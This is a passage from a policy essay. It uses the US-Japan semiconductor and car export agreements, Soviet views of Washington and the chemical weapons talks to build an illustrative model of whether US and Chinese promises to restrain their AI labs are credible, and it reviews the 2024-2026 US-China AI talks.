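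American negotiators gave little thought to how Tokyo would carry any of this out, which Irwin calls a mistake. One would expect this mistake from people who believed in Japan Inc., though Irwin doesn't say the negotiators did.

### How MITI tried to deliver

MITI had no legal power to make a company produce fewer chips or charge more for them. According to GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the report of a panel that examined the agreement after European complaints, the ministry instead called producers and exporters to meetings, asked them to stop dumping, and asked again when they ignored it. It also published a quarterly demand forecast and expected companies to bring production "almost in line" with the forecast.

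The ministry also issued export licences, which existed to keep technology from communist countries. Until January 1987, shipments worth less than 1 million yen did not need one. MITI then lowered the threshold to 50,000 yen, roughly $330, and the number of applications almost doubled. Some licences took months. MITI could not lawfully refuse a licence on the grounds that the price was too low, but exporters had to report their prices, and anyone who failed to report or lied could go to prison for up to six months.

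At first these measures didn't work. Demand was weak, and companies wanted to keep their factories busy. Nobody controlled prices inside Japan, so brokers could buy chips there and sell them cheaply abroad. When the first minimum prices made chips expensive in the United States, stories spread of traders flying chips to Canada or Mexico and driving them across the border. A car trunk could hold about 25,000 chips. Irwin reports that the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company, was one of the least cooperative companies.

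In April 1987, the GAO's *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* reported that Japanese companies were complying in the United States, while dumping continued in other countries. The companies and the ministry, MITI, were the same in both places, which suggests that the difference came from how Washington enforced the arrangement. For the American market, each company had signed its own agreement with the US Commerce Department, which collected its cost data, set its minimum price and could restart the suspended dumping case against it. For sales elsewhere, Washington relied on MITI alone.

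The comparison is imperfect, because some American buyers avoided the high prices by buying chips offshore. One electronics company's spokesman doubted that anyone in America had ever paid the first official prices. Still, I find this the most useful evidence in the episode, because the promise that only a government had made failed, while the one that companies had also signed mostly held.

### Unable or unwilling

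By early 1987 American officials had lost patience. They calculated that Japanese companies were selling DRAM in other countries at an average of 59.4 percent of fair value. In Hong Kong the CIA lured sales agents for the Japanese company Oki into a deal below the agreed price, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts.

On 27 March 1987, President Reagan announced that he would raise tariffs. His statement blamed Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement, then said that Japan "has not enforced" it (Reagan Library, 1987). The first phrase implies that the Japanese government couldn't control its companies, but the second could also mean that it didn't want to. The GAO was more open about its uncertainty, asking whether MITI lacked the determination to open the Japanese market or the ability to influence what Japanese companies bought.

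On 17 April Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. His officials attributed $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in opening the Japanese market. They targeted products made by the big chip companies, so the tariffs hurt the companies that had ignored MITI as well as the government that had failed to restrain them.

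The GAO had already suggested that sanctions might strengthen MITI's influence over the companies, and it was right, because the companies now had proof that ignoring the ministry was expensive. According to Irwin, some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. In June, after DRAM prices outside America and Japan rose to 85 percent of fair value, Reagan lifted $51 million of the tariffs in proportion. DRAM accounted for $81 million, or 60 percent, of the $135 million, and prices had risen by 26 of the 41 percentage points needed to reach fair value, which comes to $51 million. By November, his administration had concluded that the dumping was over, and Reagan (1987) announced a further reduction in *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade*.

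MITI had therefore gained control over the companies while trying to keep a promise that assumed it already had it. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who had pushed for the agreement, later called it "the supreme irony" that American free-traders were asking Japan to organise a cartel. When MITI asked for a 10 percent production cut, the American chip industry accused it of interfering in the market.

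Compliance also became profitable. Demand for computers recovered, the production cuts kept chips scarce, and market analysts put Japanese companies' 1988 profits on the newest type of DRAM at $1.2 billion. It is hard to know how well companies would have obeyed MITI if the slump had continued.

### When a request counts as control

Japan told the GATT panel that its companies had limited exports voluntarily, because MITI's requests were not legally binding. The panel rejected this defence after considering whether the companies had enough reason to comply and whether the export limits depended essentially on what the government did. The companies knew that Tokyo had made a promise to Washington, that breaking it would hurt Japan, and that MITI could identify anyone who sold too cheaply. They had also gone on producing and selling freely until MITI tightened its measures. The panel concluded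 that the requests differed from mandatory rules only in form.

I think this is a better test of control than counting shareholdings or legal powers, because it compares what companies did before and after the government acted. But the panel had the ministry's measures, the price data and the Japanese government's account of both. An American analyst looking at a Chinese lab would usually have much less evidence.

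Japan changed its account of how much control it had over its companies to suit its audience and the case it was making. In an earlier dispute over farm imports, it had argued that guidance could count as a government measure even if it was not mandatory, because farmers followed it. It argued the opposite about chips. In April 1987 it had described "recently-ordered production cut-backs" to Washington, a phrase the panel then used against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling* reported that, after the ruling, Japan told the Americans it could no longer continue any of its measures but took a different position with the Europeans.

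### Why the car limit held

Five years before the chip agreement, Japan had promised to limit its car exports to the United States, and it kept that promise. American carmakers were losing sales and Congress was threatening quotas. In May 1981 MITI announced a limit of 1.68 million cars for the year from April, down from about 1.82 million exported in 1980. It divided the total among the companies and could require export licences if any of them exceeded its share. The companies kept to the limit, which stayed the same for three years and was then raised.

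Toyota and Nissan disliked the limit on car exports and were hardly more eager to obey than the chip makers were. But the limit was much easier to enforce than a ban on dumping chips, because only a handful of companies exported cars, all the restricted cars went to one country, and customs officers could count them as they came off a ship. To find dumped chips, an official had to know what each company spent on making them and what a broker in Hong Kong paid.

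The companies also gained from the limit. Fewer Japanese cars meant higher prices, and the economist Robert Crandall estimated that American buyers paid over $900 more for each Japanese car. Carmakers shipped more expensive models to earn more within their quotas. They could also avoid the limit lawfully by building cars in America, as Honda began to do in Ohio in 1982.

An American who looked only at cars would have concluded that MITI could deliver whatever it promised. The 1986 chip agreement showed that the ministry's record with cars was a poor guide to what it could deliver in chips.

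### Soviet theories of who ruled Washington

Soviet officials had to judge America through the official doctrine of "state-monopoly capitalism", under which the largest companies and the state had joined forces. In its 1961 programme, the Soviet Communist Party described the two as a single mechanism for enriching the monopolies and preparing for war. The same year, President Eisenhower warned in his farewell speech of the influence of a "military-industrial complex", and Soviet writers quoted the speech for decades.

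The theory left room for argument about whether the state or the monopolies were in charge. In 1946 the Soviet economist Eugen Varga argued that capitalist governments could sometimes act against particular monopolies to save the whole system. The authorities closed his institute and he had to recant. Stalin wrote in 1952 that the monopolies had subjugated the state.

By the 1970s specialists in Moscow had more freedom. The Canadian political scientist Franklyn Griffiths found no single Soviet view of Washington in their writing, as he reported in *The Sources of American Conduct* (1984). Some writers still saw a government controlled by big business. Others saw a state with some independence and a ruling class that disagreed over military spending and relations with Moscow. The difference mattered for policy. If arms makers ran Washington, an American promise to limit weapons was probably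 a trick, but if moderates and militarists were competing for influence, Soviet restraint might help the moderates.

In the trade agreement of 1972, President Nixon promised to lower tariffs on Soviet goods, and much of big business wanted the sales. Congress then made the lower tariffs conditional on the Soviet Union letting more people emigrate, most of them Jews. Moscow rejected those terms in January 1975 and the deal collapsed. A theory in which monopolies control the state explains this badly, because the companies could not secure the deal. Jervis's picture of an overcentralised rival also explains it badly if applied to Nixon, who could not keep his promise.

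Jervis also mentions research suggesting that Soviet leaders believed nothing happens by accident. Leaders who believed this would find it particularly hard to accept that an American president had simply lost a vote.

### American pictures of Soviet industry

Americans had better reasons to assume central control of Soviet industry, since the state owned the factories and planned their output. Many scholars in the 1950s described a totalitarian system in which orders came from the top. But when Joseph Berliner interviewed former managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), they described hiding spare capacity from the planners, padding their reports and sending fixers to obtain supplies. The state could therefore order a factory to meet a target without knowing how much it could produce.

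Arms makers had even more influence. In the late 1960s two Soviet missile designers, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, fought so bitterly over whose missile the country should build that people in the industry called it a little civil war. The leadership settled the dispute by approving both. Many American analysts later took the two missiles, the SS-17 and SS-19, as part of a deliberate drive for superiority. Jervis cites a 1966 paper in which the defence analyst Andrew Marshall had already criticised Western explanations of Soviet forces for ignoring such internal bargaining.

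After the Cold War, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995). They found that the defence industry had used its political influence to sell the armed forces more weapons than they asked for, including some they didn't want. Officers had a motive to blame the factories, which may have distorted their memories. But if their accounts were broadly right, the Soviet state had trouble restraining arms makers even though it owned them all.

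Suspicion was sometimes justified. In the 1970s the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a seemingly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed biological weapons, in breach of a treaty Moscow had signed in 1972. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed America was doing the same. As late as 1994, Russian inspectors visited sites connected with the drug company Pfizer, looking for evidence of a weapons programme. The Russians made the error Jervis describes, but anyone who had used his hypothesis to dismiss American worries about Soviet laboratories would have been badly wrong.

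### Whose factories would open

The two governments' different relations with industry became a practical problem in the talks on banning chemical weapons. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so a ban would do little unless inspectors could visit chemical plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) notes that earlier arms treaties had rarely affected private industry.

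On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. Its boldest idea was an "open invitation" that let any country demand an inspection of another at short notice, with no right of refusal. But the invitation covered only facilities that a government owned or controlled.

A Soviet text from 1984, which the Marxists Internet Archive publishes as *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, objects that the clause would cover every chemical plant in a socialist country but exempt most plants in the United States. It reports that a journalist raised this problem at a Washington press conference the day after Bush spoke, and that a State Department spokesman had no coherent answer. The draft also let private companies keep making extremely poisonous chemicals for peaceful purposes, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit that work to one supervised plant in each country.

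The Americans had a legal reason for the gap. According to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written during the talks, the drafters had in mind the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. A president can open an army depot to foreign inspectors but cannot simply order a private company to let them in. That distinction hardly existed in the Soviet Union, where the state owned industry. The wording therefore exposed the Soviet economy far more than the American one, though it may have looked neutral in Washington.

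Critics outside the Soviet bloc agreed. The Pacific Tribune (1986), a communist newspaper in Canada, quoted the disarmament specialist William Epstein, who wrote in 1984 that Moscow would clearly reject such "free-wheeling verification". But at that time Moscow opposed any inspection on request that it could not refuse, whoever owned the plant. The complaint about private companies was correct, but it also suited a government that did not want the inspectors.

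### From ownership to jurisdiction

The United States made the first change to the text in April 1986, when it extended the open invitation to any facility, private or public, that supplied goods or services to a government. UNIDIR explains that the United States did this to avoid discriminating against countries with little or no private chemical industry. The change brought in defence contractors but still left out private plants that sold only to farmers or other companies. Moscow wanted all private plants covered, including those that American companies owned abroad.

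In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections without a right of refusal, dropping the Soviet objection in principle. The Pentagon and American companies then had to take the American proposal much more seriously. In 1991 the United States itself backed away from inspections "anywhere, anytime" and proposed giving the inspected country more control over access.

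The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention dropped the distinction between public and private. In the text printed by Croatia's official gazette, Narodne novine, a state must destroy chemical weapons and the plants that make them in "any place under its jurisdiction or control". It must also pass laws that bind people and companies on its territory. Routine inspections depend on which chemicals a plant handles and in what quantities. A country that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection of a public or private site, though the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

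The treaty had established that Washington was responsible for private plants, but the constitutional problem remained, and American law still limited the access Washington could give inspectors. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty required them to have a warrant if a company refused them entry, and it let the president block an inspection on national security grounds.

### What carries over to AI

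The chemical talks offer the clearest lesson for an AI agreement. If a treaty covered only "state-controlled" labs, Washington and Beijing would argue for years over whether it covered DeepSeek or a Pentagon supplier. A rule about the size of a training run would avoid that argument because it would apply equally to public and private laboratories. It would not settle whether each government could enforce the rule.

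On enforcement, the Japanese cases are more instructive, particularly the contrast between them.

| | Car exports, 1981 | Chip prices, 1986 | A cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must check | Cars arriving by ship | Costs and sale prices | Computing inside data centres |
| An obvious way round | Building cars in America | Selling through brokers | Training in a third country |
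| Effect on companies | Higher prices per car | Large profits once demand recovered | Savings for labs in the lead, losses for those catching up |
| Remedy for a breach | A smaller quota | Tariffs until prices rise | None that can recall a published model |

A cap on training looks more like the chip agreement than the car limit. Frontier labs are few, as the carmakers were, but their work is hard to see from outside, and a company could move it abroad. The effect on companies may combine the two. Japan's car quotas were based on past sales, so they protected companies that were already large. A training cap might similarly suit a lab with the best model and anger one that needs a bigger training run to catch up.

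The time it takes to secure compliance is a more serious difference. Japanese companies kept dumping chips in other countries for months after the agreement was signed, and Washington found full compliance only after 14 months. Chip makers lost sales in the meantime, but higher prices could eventually repair much of the damage. In 14 months an AI lab could train and publish more than one generation of models.

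Washington also had leverage over Tokyo that neither side has in the AI talks. Japan depended on American customers and American troops for its defence, and it did not respond to the tariffs with its own. China could respond by restricting minerals that American industry needs. If an AI agreement began to fail, the wronged government might have to either tolerate the breach or leave the deal, with no measured penalty available to make the other side's companies comply again.

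Beijing is also far more powerful at home than MITI was. The ministry had to persuade a parliament that could reject its bills, and Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that following official guidance did not automatically excuse oil companies from the law against price-fixing. No Chinese court would protect a lab that defied the Party. MITI's failures therefore don't show that Beijing would fail in the same way, but they do show why Beijing's success in one case, such as the Manus sale, is weak evidence that it could keep a promise that is harder to check and requires companies to give up more.

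## Why visible control makes a promise more credible and the companies more threatening

Suppose Beijing ordered Alibaba to abandon a large training run, and the company shut it down that afternoon while foreign inspectors watched. An American official who had doubted that China could enforce a limit on training would now doubt it less. But the official would also have seen how quickly a leading lab obeys the Chinese state, and might wonder what else the state could make Alibaba do.

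Visible control over companies makes a government's promise of restraint more believable, but it also makes the companies more alarming. This is the credibility–threat dilemma. A simple model shows when each effect is stronger.

### When to accept a promise

Imagine that you advise one of the two governments. The other has promised that its labs will hold back if yours do. You need to estimate five things:

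- s, the chance that the other government could stop its companies (which includes noticing what they are doing)
- w, the chance that it would be willing to
- d, its power to direct its companies, from 0 to 1
- B, what you gain if both sides hold back
- L, what you lose if only you do

B and L are measured against having no deal. If ability and willingness are independent, the chance that the other side keeps its promise is s·w, so accepting the deal is worth, on average:

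s·w·B − (1 − s·w)·L

You should accept if this is above zero, which is the case when:

s·w > L / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of compliance you can accept. If you would lose as much from being cheated as you would gain from a deal that held, the chance of compliance must be above 50 percent. If you would lose three times as much, it must be above 75 percent.

The dilemma arises because L depends on d. If the other side's labs keep working while yours pause, you lose customers and perhaps a technical lead, whatever their government is like. If that government can also direct its labs, it can use their lead to launch cyberattacks or build better weapons, and you lose much more.

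The numbers below are invented. They assume that B is 4, L is 4 + 10d and w is 0.8.

| s | d | L | Chance that the promise is kept | Chance you need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.32 | 0.64 | Reject |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.64 | Accept |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.76 | Reject |

Raising s from 0.4 to 0.9 makes the deal viable. Then raising d from 0.3 to 0.9 makes it unviable again, even though the other government is just as likely to keep its word as before.

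A display of control can reassure people who already think the other government means well and worry people who don't. Suppose that s is 0.9 and d is 0.3, and that new evidence raises both by 0.1. The deal's average value rises from 0.92 to 1.6. But if you had put the other government's willingness at only 0.3, the same evidence would lower the deal's average value from −4.03 to −4.4.

### American and Chinese estimates

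A deal is possible only if both governments accept it, and their analysts would start from very different estimates. The next table expresses the main American and Chinese judgements as numbers for the model. These numbers are also invented, and only their rough order matters.

| Belief | s | d | w | Chance kept | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American: Chinese labs act for the state | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
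| Chinese: capital drives American labs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Chinese: American labs serve Washington | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Chinese: Washington can enlist the labs but not restrain them | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

An American who thinks Chinese labs act for the state already believes that Beijing can stop them, so another crackdown like the Manus reversal would add little to that belief. Even if s rose to 1, the chance of compliance would be only 0.5, because this American, like Treasury Secretary Bessent, doubts Beijing's willingness.

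A Chinese official who thinks capital drives the American labs has the opposite doubt. Even if the official fully trusted the president's sincerity, the chance of compliance would rise only to 0.2, because the official doesn't think the president could make the labs obey. Putnam writes that officials in Germany, an American ally, had a similar doubt in the mid-1980s. They feared that the Reagan administration could not deliver any promise to cut the budget deficit, however well-intentioned the president was.

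Washington therefore has more to gain than Beijing from showing that it can stop its labs. I think this is the model's most useful result because it depends on what each side doubts, not on the exact numbers. The gain would be smaller with a Chinese official who thinks the labs serve Washington. Evidence that a lab can refuse military work would reassure that official more.

In 2026 Washington gave Chinese analysts reason to see its promises as more credible and American AI companies as more threatening. It took Anthropic's best models off the market, which suggested that it could stop a lab. It also punished Anthropic for its limits on military use, which suggested that it wanted to direct one.

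Beijing's problem is harder, because displays of power don't prove good intentions. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, which corresponds to w. In his model, a government can strengthen the other side's trust by taking a risk for the sake of cooperation that an untrustworthy government would not take. This works if trustworthy governments are more willing to run such risks. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the predicted effects.

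However, Kydd's model has no equivalent of s, because it treats each side as a single actor. If China publicly shut down one of its army's AI projects, Americans might reasonably trust Beijing more, but they would learn little about whether it could stop DeepSeek.

### The cost of being cheated

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains why L matters so much. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a country takes to make itself safer make other countries less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, for example, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade.

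A government's control over its AI labs resembles that navy because it can serve a harmless purpose or a hostile one. But British warships mainly protected Britain, whereas control strong enough to enforce a limit on AI labs also benefits the rival, which may even have asked for it. A government may therefore alarm its rival by doing what the rival wanted.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. AI analysts disagree similarly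 about how much damage a rival's lead of a few months could do. Those who think it could be decisive would set L so high that hardly any promise would be good enough.

Jervis also considers what a government could gain by cheating while the other side holds back. The model leaves this out by treating w as fixed. A government that can direct its labs has more to gain from a secret training run, because it can use the resulting AI system for its own purposes. A high d may therefore lower w as well as raise L, which would make the dilemma worse than calculated.

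One objection is that B should rise with d too, because a race against state-directed labs is more dangerous than a race against ordinary companies, so ending it is worth more. If B were 4 + 5d, the chance needed when d is 0.9 would be 0.60 instead of 0.76, and the deal would pass. Greater power to direct therefore raises the chance needed only if L grows proportionally faster than B.

The history of nuclear weapons supports this objection. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, although each had complete control over its own. Both had a lot to gain from slowing the race. Each also kept enough missiles to retaliate, so moderate cheating would not have been fatal. Jervis counts such mutual deterrence among the conditions that make cooperation easier. An AI agreement would be easier to accept if each side could catch up quickly after discovering a breach,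 perhaps by keeping its chips and engineers ready. Such preparations would help less if a cheater could gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

Jervis also suggests dividing a large deal into a series of small ones. If ten short pauses replaced one long one, B and L would shrink by the same proportion for each pause, so the chance of compliance you need would stay the same. The benefit comes from w, because a government that cheats during the first pause loses the other nine. Schelling (1956) adds in *An Essay on Bargaining* that small early bargains let each side show that it understands the long-term value of being trusted. A series of pauses would also test s, since each would show whether the companies had obeyed.

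### Stopping without directing

Under the model, a government might escape the dilemma by combining a high s with a low d. Washington could pass a law that lets a civilian agency halt training runs above a certain size but gives it no say over what the labs build. Beijing could let inspectors watch its regulators shut down a data centre while keeping the army away from the labs.

Beijing's record with its technology companies and Washington's with Anthropic suggest that both governments are already closer to this combination than their rivals tend to assume.

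The strongest objection is that the two powers may come from the same agencies and laws. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make labs report their safety tests, and Hegseth later threatened to use the same law against Anthropic. In China, officials who influence which labs get computing power could use that influence to enforce a limit or to reward military work. And any official who can stop a company can threaten to do so unless it provides some unrelated service, much as Hegseth tried to do with his boycott.

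But such a threat works only if the official can choose whether to carry it out. Schelling describes police forces that gave officers numbered traffic tickets they could not erase. Once an officer had written down a car's licence number, the driver had nothing to gain from threats. Yale protected its teachers in a similar way by not letting them change a grade after recording it. An official who cannot exempt a lab from a training cap has no exemption to offer in return for military help. A law could set the cap, forbid exemptions and let a lab appeal against any order that went beyond it.

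I find this reply fairly convincing for the United States, although Hegseth's other legal powers would remain. It is weaker for China, where no court could hold the Party to a rule it wanted to bend. Beijing would probably have to let foreign inspectors see how it applied the cap to every large lab, including those that work for the army.

The Japanese ministry MITI offers some evidence that an agency can be much better at stopping companies than at directing them. It eventually restrained steelmakers and chip makers, but it could not make carmakers merge.

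The separation also doesn't need to be complete. In the invented example, if s is 0.9 and w is 0.8, the deal passes as long as d stays below about 0.63.

A government that cannot give up the power to direct its labs could build a record of not using it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports the nearest experimental evidence, from a survey that asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, people found its threats more believable, but they found it harder to believe its assurance that it would show restraint if the United States gave in. A history of Chinese restraint in earlier disputes made the assurance more believable.

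The experiment was about one country's power over another, not a government's power over its companies, and it surveyed ordinary citizens rather than officials. It still suggests that people who fear a powerful government pay attention to how it has behaved. By that standard, Washington reassured Chinese observers a little in 2018, when it didn't punish Google for giving up a Pentagon contract, and undid that reassurance in 2026.

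### Why a government might prefer to look weak

Schelling explains why a government making a promise may not want to seem in control, although the model assumes that it does. In bargaining, he writes, "weakness is often strength", because a negotiator who cannot make a concession puts pressure on the other side to make one. Union leaders sometimes stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders can no longer control them. The employer then faces a strike that the leaders could not prevent.

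Putnam builds this into his "two-level game", in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and with groups at home at the same time. The leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements that the groups at home would approve. They can withhold approval without a vote. If a government agrees on an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and its labour unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as a failure to ratify. AI labs that found ways round a training cap would also be withholding approval.

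A small win-set helps a government get better terms. While negotiating the Panama Canal treaty, the American Secretary of State kept warning the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it. American negotiators could similarly tell Beijing that Congress and the labs would never tolerate a strict cap. Putnam argues that an entrenched dictatorship is less able to claim convincingly that pressure at home rules out a bad deal, so Beijing would find this tactic harder to use.

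But the smaller the win-set, the greater the risk that the government cannot deliver. Schelling illustrates this with the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a company that they could not hold to a contract. A government that cannot bind its labs is in a similar position, so its rival has little reason to offer anything in return for its promise.

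A government therefore has a reason to play down its control over its labs while the two sides negotiate terms, and to play it up once they have agreed. The other side will notice the change. When talks turn to concessions, an analyst should be especially sceptical of a government that says it cannot control its labs.

In the 1960s American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of setting import duties, but Congress refused to approve the change. This made other countries warier of American trade promises. In 1974 Congress passed a law that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on trade deals, with no amendments. American negotiators were then less able to use Congress as an excuse for refusing concessions, but other governments had more reason to believe that Congress would approve a deal. A similar procedure for an AI agreement would make an American promise more credible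 without giving the government any new power to direct the labs.

### Whom to blame for a rogue lab

If a Chinese lab broke a training cap, Washington would have to decide whether Beijing had allowed it. If Beijing seemed to have full control over its companies, it could not credibly blame the lab, as a government that seemed weaker could, even if the lab had acted without permission.

The model can show how large this difference might be. Assume that a government unwilling to keep its promise always lets a breach happen, while a willing one fails to prevent it with probability 1 − s. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that the government was willing, given that a breach has happened:

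w(1 − s) / (1 − s·w)

If w starts at 0.8, the breach lowers it to 0.71 for a government with an s of 0.4, but to 0.29 for one with an s of 0.9. If the estimates of s stay the same, the strong government's next promise has a 0.26 chance of being kept, slightly less than the weak government's 0.28. In practice, the rival would probably lower its estimate of s as well.

Research on peace talks has found a similar pattern. *Sabotaging the Peace (2002)* uses a game-theoretic model and the Israeli–Palestinian case to study why extremist violence derails some negotiations and not others. Violence is most likely to derail talks when the targeted side believes the moderates on the other side are strong, because people then think the moderates could have prevented it. When the moderates seem weak, an attack reveals less about their intentions.

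An AI lab that breaks rules usually does so for profit, not to wreck a treaty. But a lab that stood to lose heavily from a training cap might want the agreement to collapse. Kydd and Walter describe "spoilers" as attackers who try to persuade the enemy that the moderates are weak and untrustworthy. A lab could do the same by breaking the cap openly, and the breach would do more damage to the agreement if the lab's government seemed to be in full control.

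The events of 2026 suggest Beijing would get less benefit of the doubt than Washington. Some American headlines blamed "China" for the alleged distillation by Chinese labs, while Chinese commentators mostly blamed OpenAI and its industry for the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese labs allegedly targeted American ones, while OpenAI's models had not attacked a Chinese company.

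Deniability helps an honest government's agreement survive an accident, but it also tempts a dishonest government to look away while a lab cheats, since its excuse will sound plausible. A government without that excuse has a stronger reason to police its labs. Putnam thinks that concern for reputation limits this kind of deception, but he leaves open how far a reputation carries over between a country and its negotiators.

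When nobody can observe whether someone kept a promise, Schelling suggests tying the bargain to something people can observe. A politician who buys votes in a secret ballot may pay only if he wins the election, and an employer may punish all the staff for one person's theft. An AI agreement could similarly make each government pay a set penalty for any breach on its territory, whatever the cause. That would be unfair to a government that had honestly tried to stop a lab, but the two sides would not have to settle whether it had tried.

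President Reagan's 1987 tariffs on Japan worked roughly like this, since his officials imposed them without settling whether MITI, Japan's trade ministry, was unable or unwilling to stop chip dumping.

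## How judgements of control entered the US–China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and late 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. Nothing they agreed to requires a company to slow down, hold back a model or let anyone see inside its labs. Because neither government has made a promise about AI labs, neither has yet had to decide whom to blame for a broken one.

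### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The talks grew out of a summit in November 2023, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House's account of the agreement mentioned the risks of advanced AI, while the vaguer Chinese statement listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics.

American and Chinese officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. Chhabra later joined Anthropic and testified to the Senate on its behalf in 2025. A Chinese official who met him in Geneva could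 take that move as a sign that Anthropic serves Washington, or that AI labs can hire whomever they like from the US government.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government would have kept humans in charge of that decision whatever the other did, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither government needed an AI lab's cooperation to keep its promise.

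### Three summits in 2026

Official talks then lapsed until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that they would talk (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

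American officials wanted a joint working group with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, and hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington in September. After many delays, the two sides squeezed AI into trade negotiations, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers their discussion of AI in one sentence.

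At the Washington summit days later, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both describe commitments by the two countries and include none for companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk attended the White House dinner for Xi, held the day before the agreement was announced. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

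Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation.

The next day Bessent described a military understanding in a television interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a skirmish would breach the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained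 how the understanding will work. The details appear to come only from Bessent. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. By early December, neither government appeared to have published rules for the incident channel or a definition of the guardrails.

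### Promises that leave the companies out

| Date | What the governments agreed | Who must act | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political leaders and armed forces | None |
| May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Officials | None |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Officials | None stated, though officials will depend on labs' reports |
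| November 2026 | Minimum guardrails, by Trump's account | Unclear | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Humans will take part in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Armed forces | None stated |

These are political undertakings, so they don't legally bind even the governments. The military understanding sounds like one of the limits that Anthropic sought in its Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic in February for seeking them. But a government can later interpret or drop a limit it has accepted on its own forces, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not drop alone. A Chinese official could therefore believe Trump's promise about the military and still think that Trump has no control over the labs.

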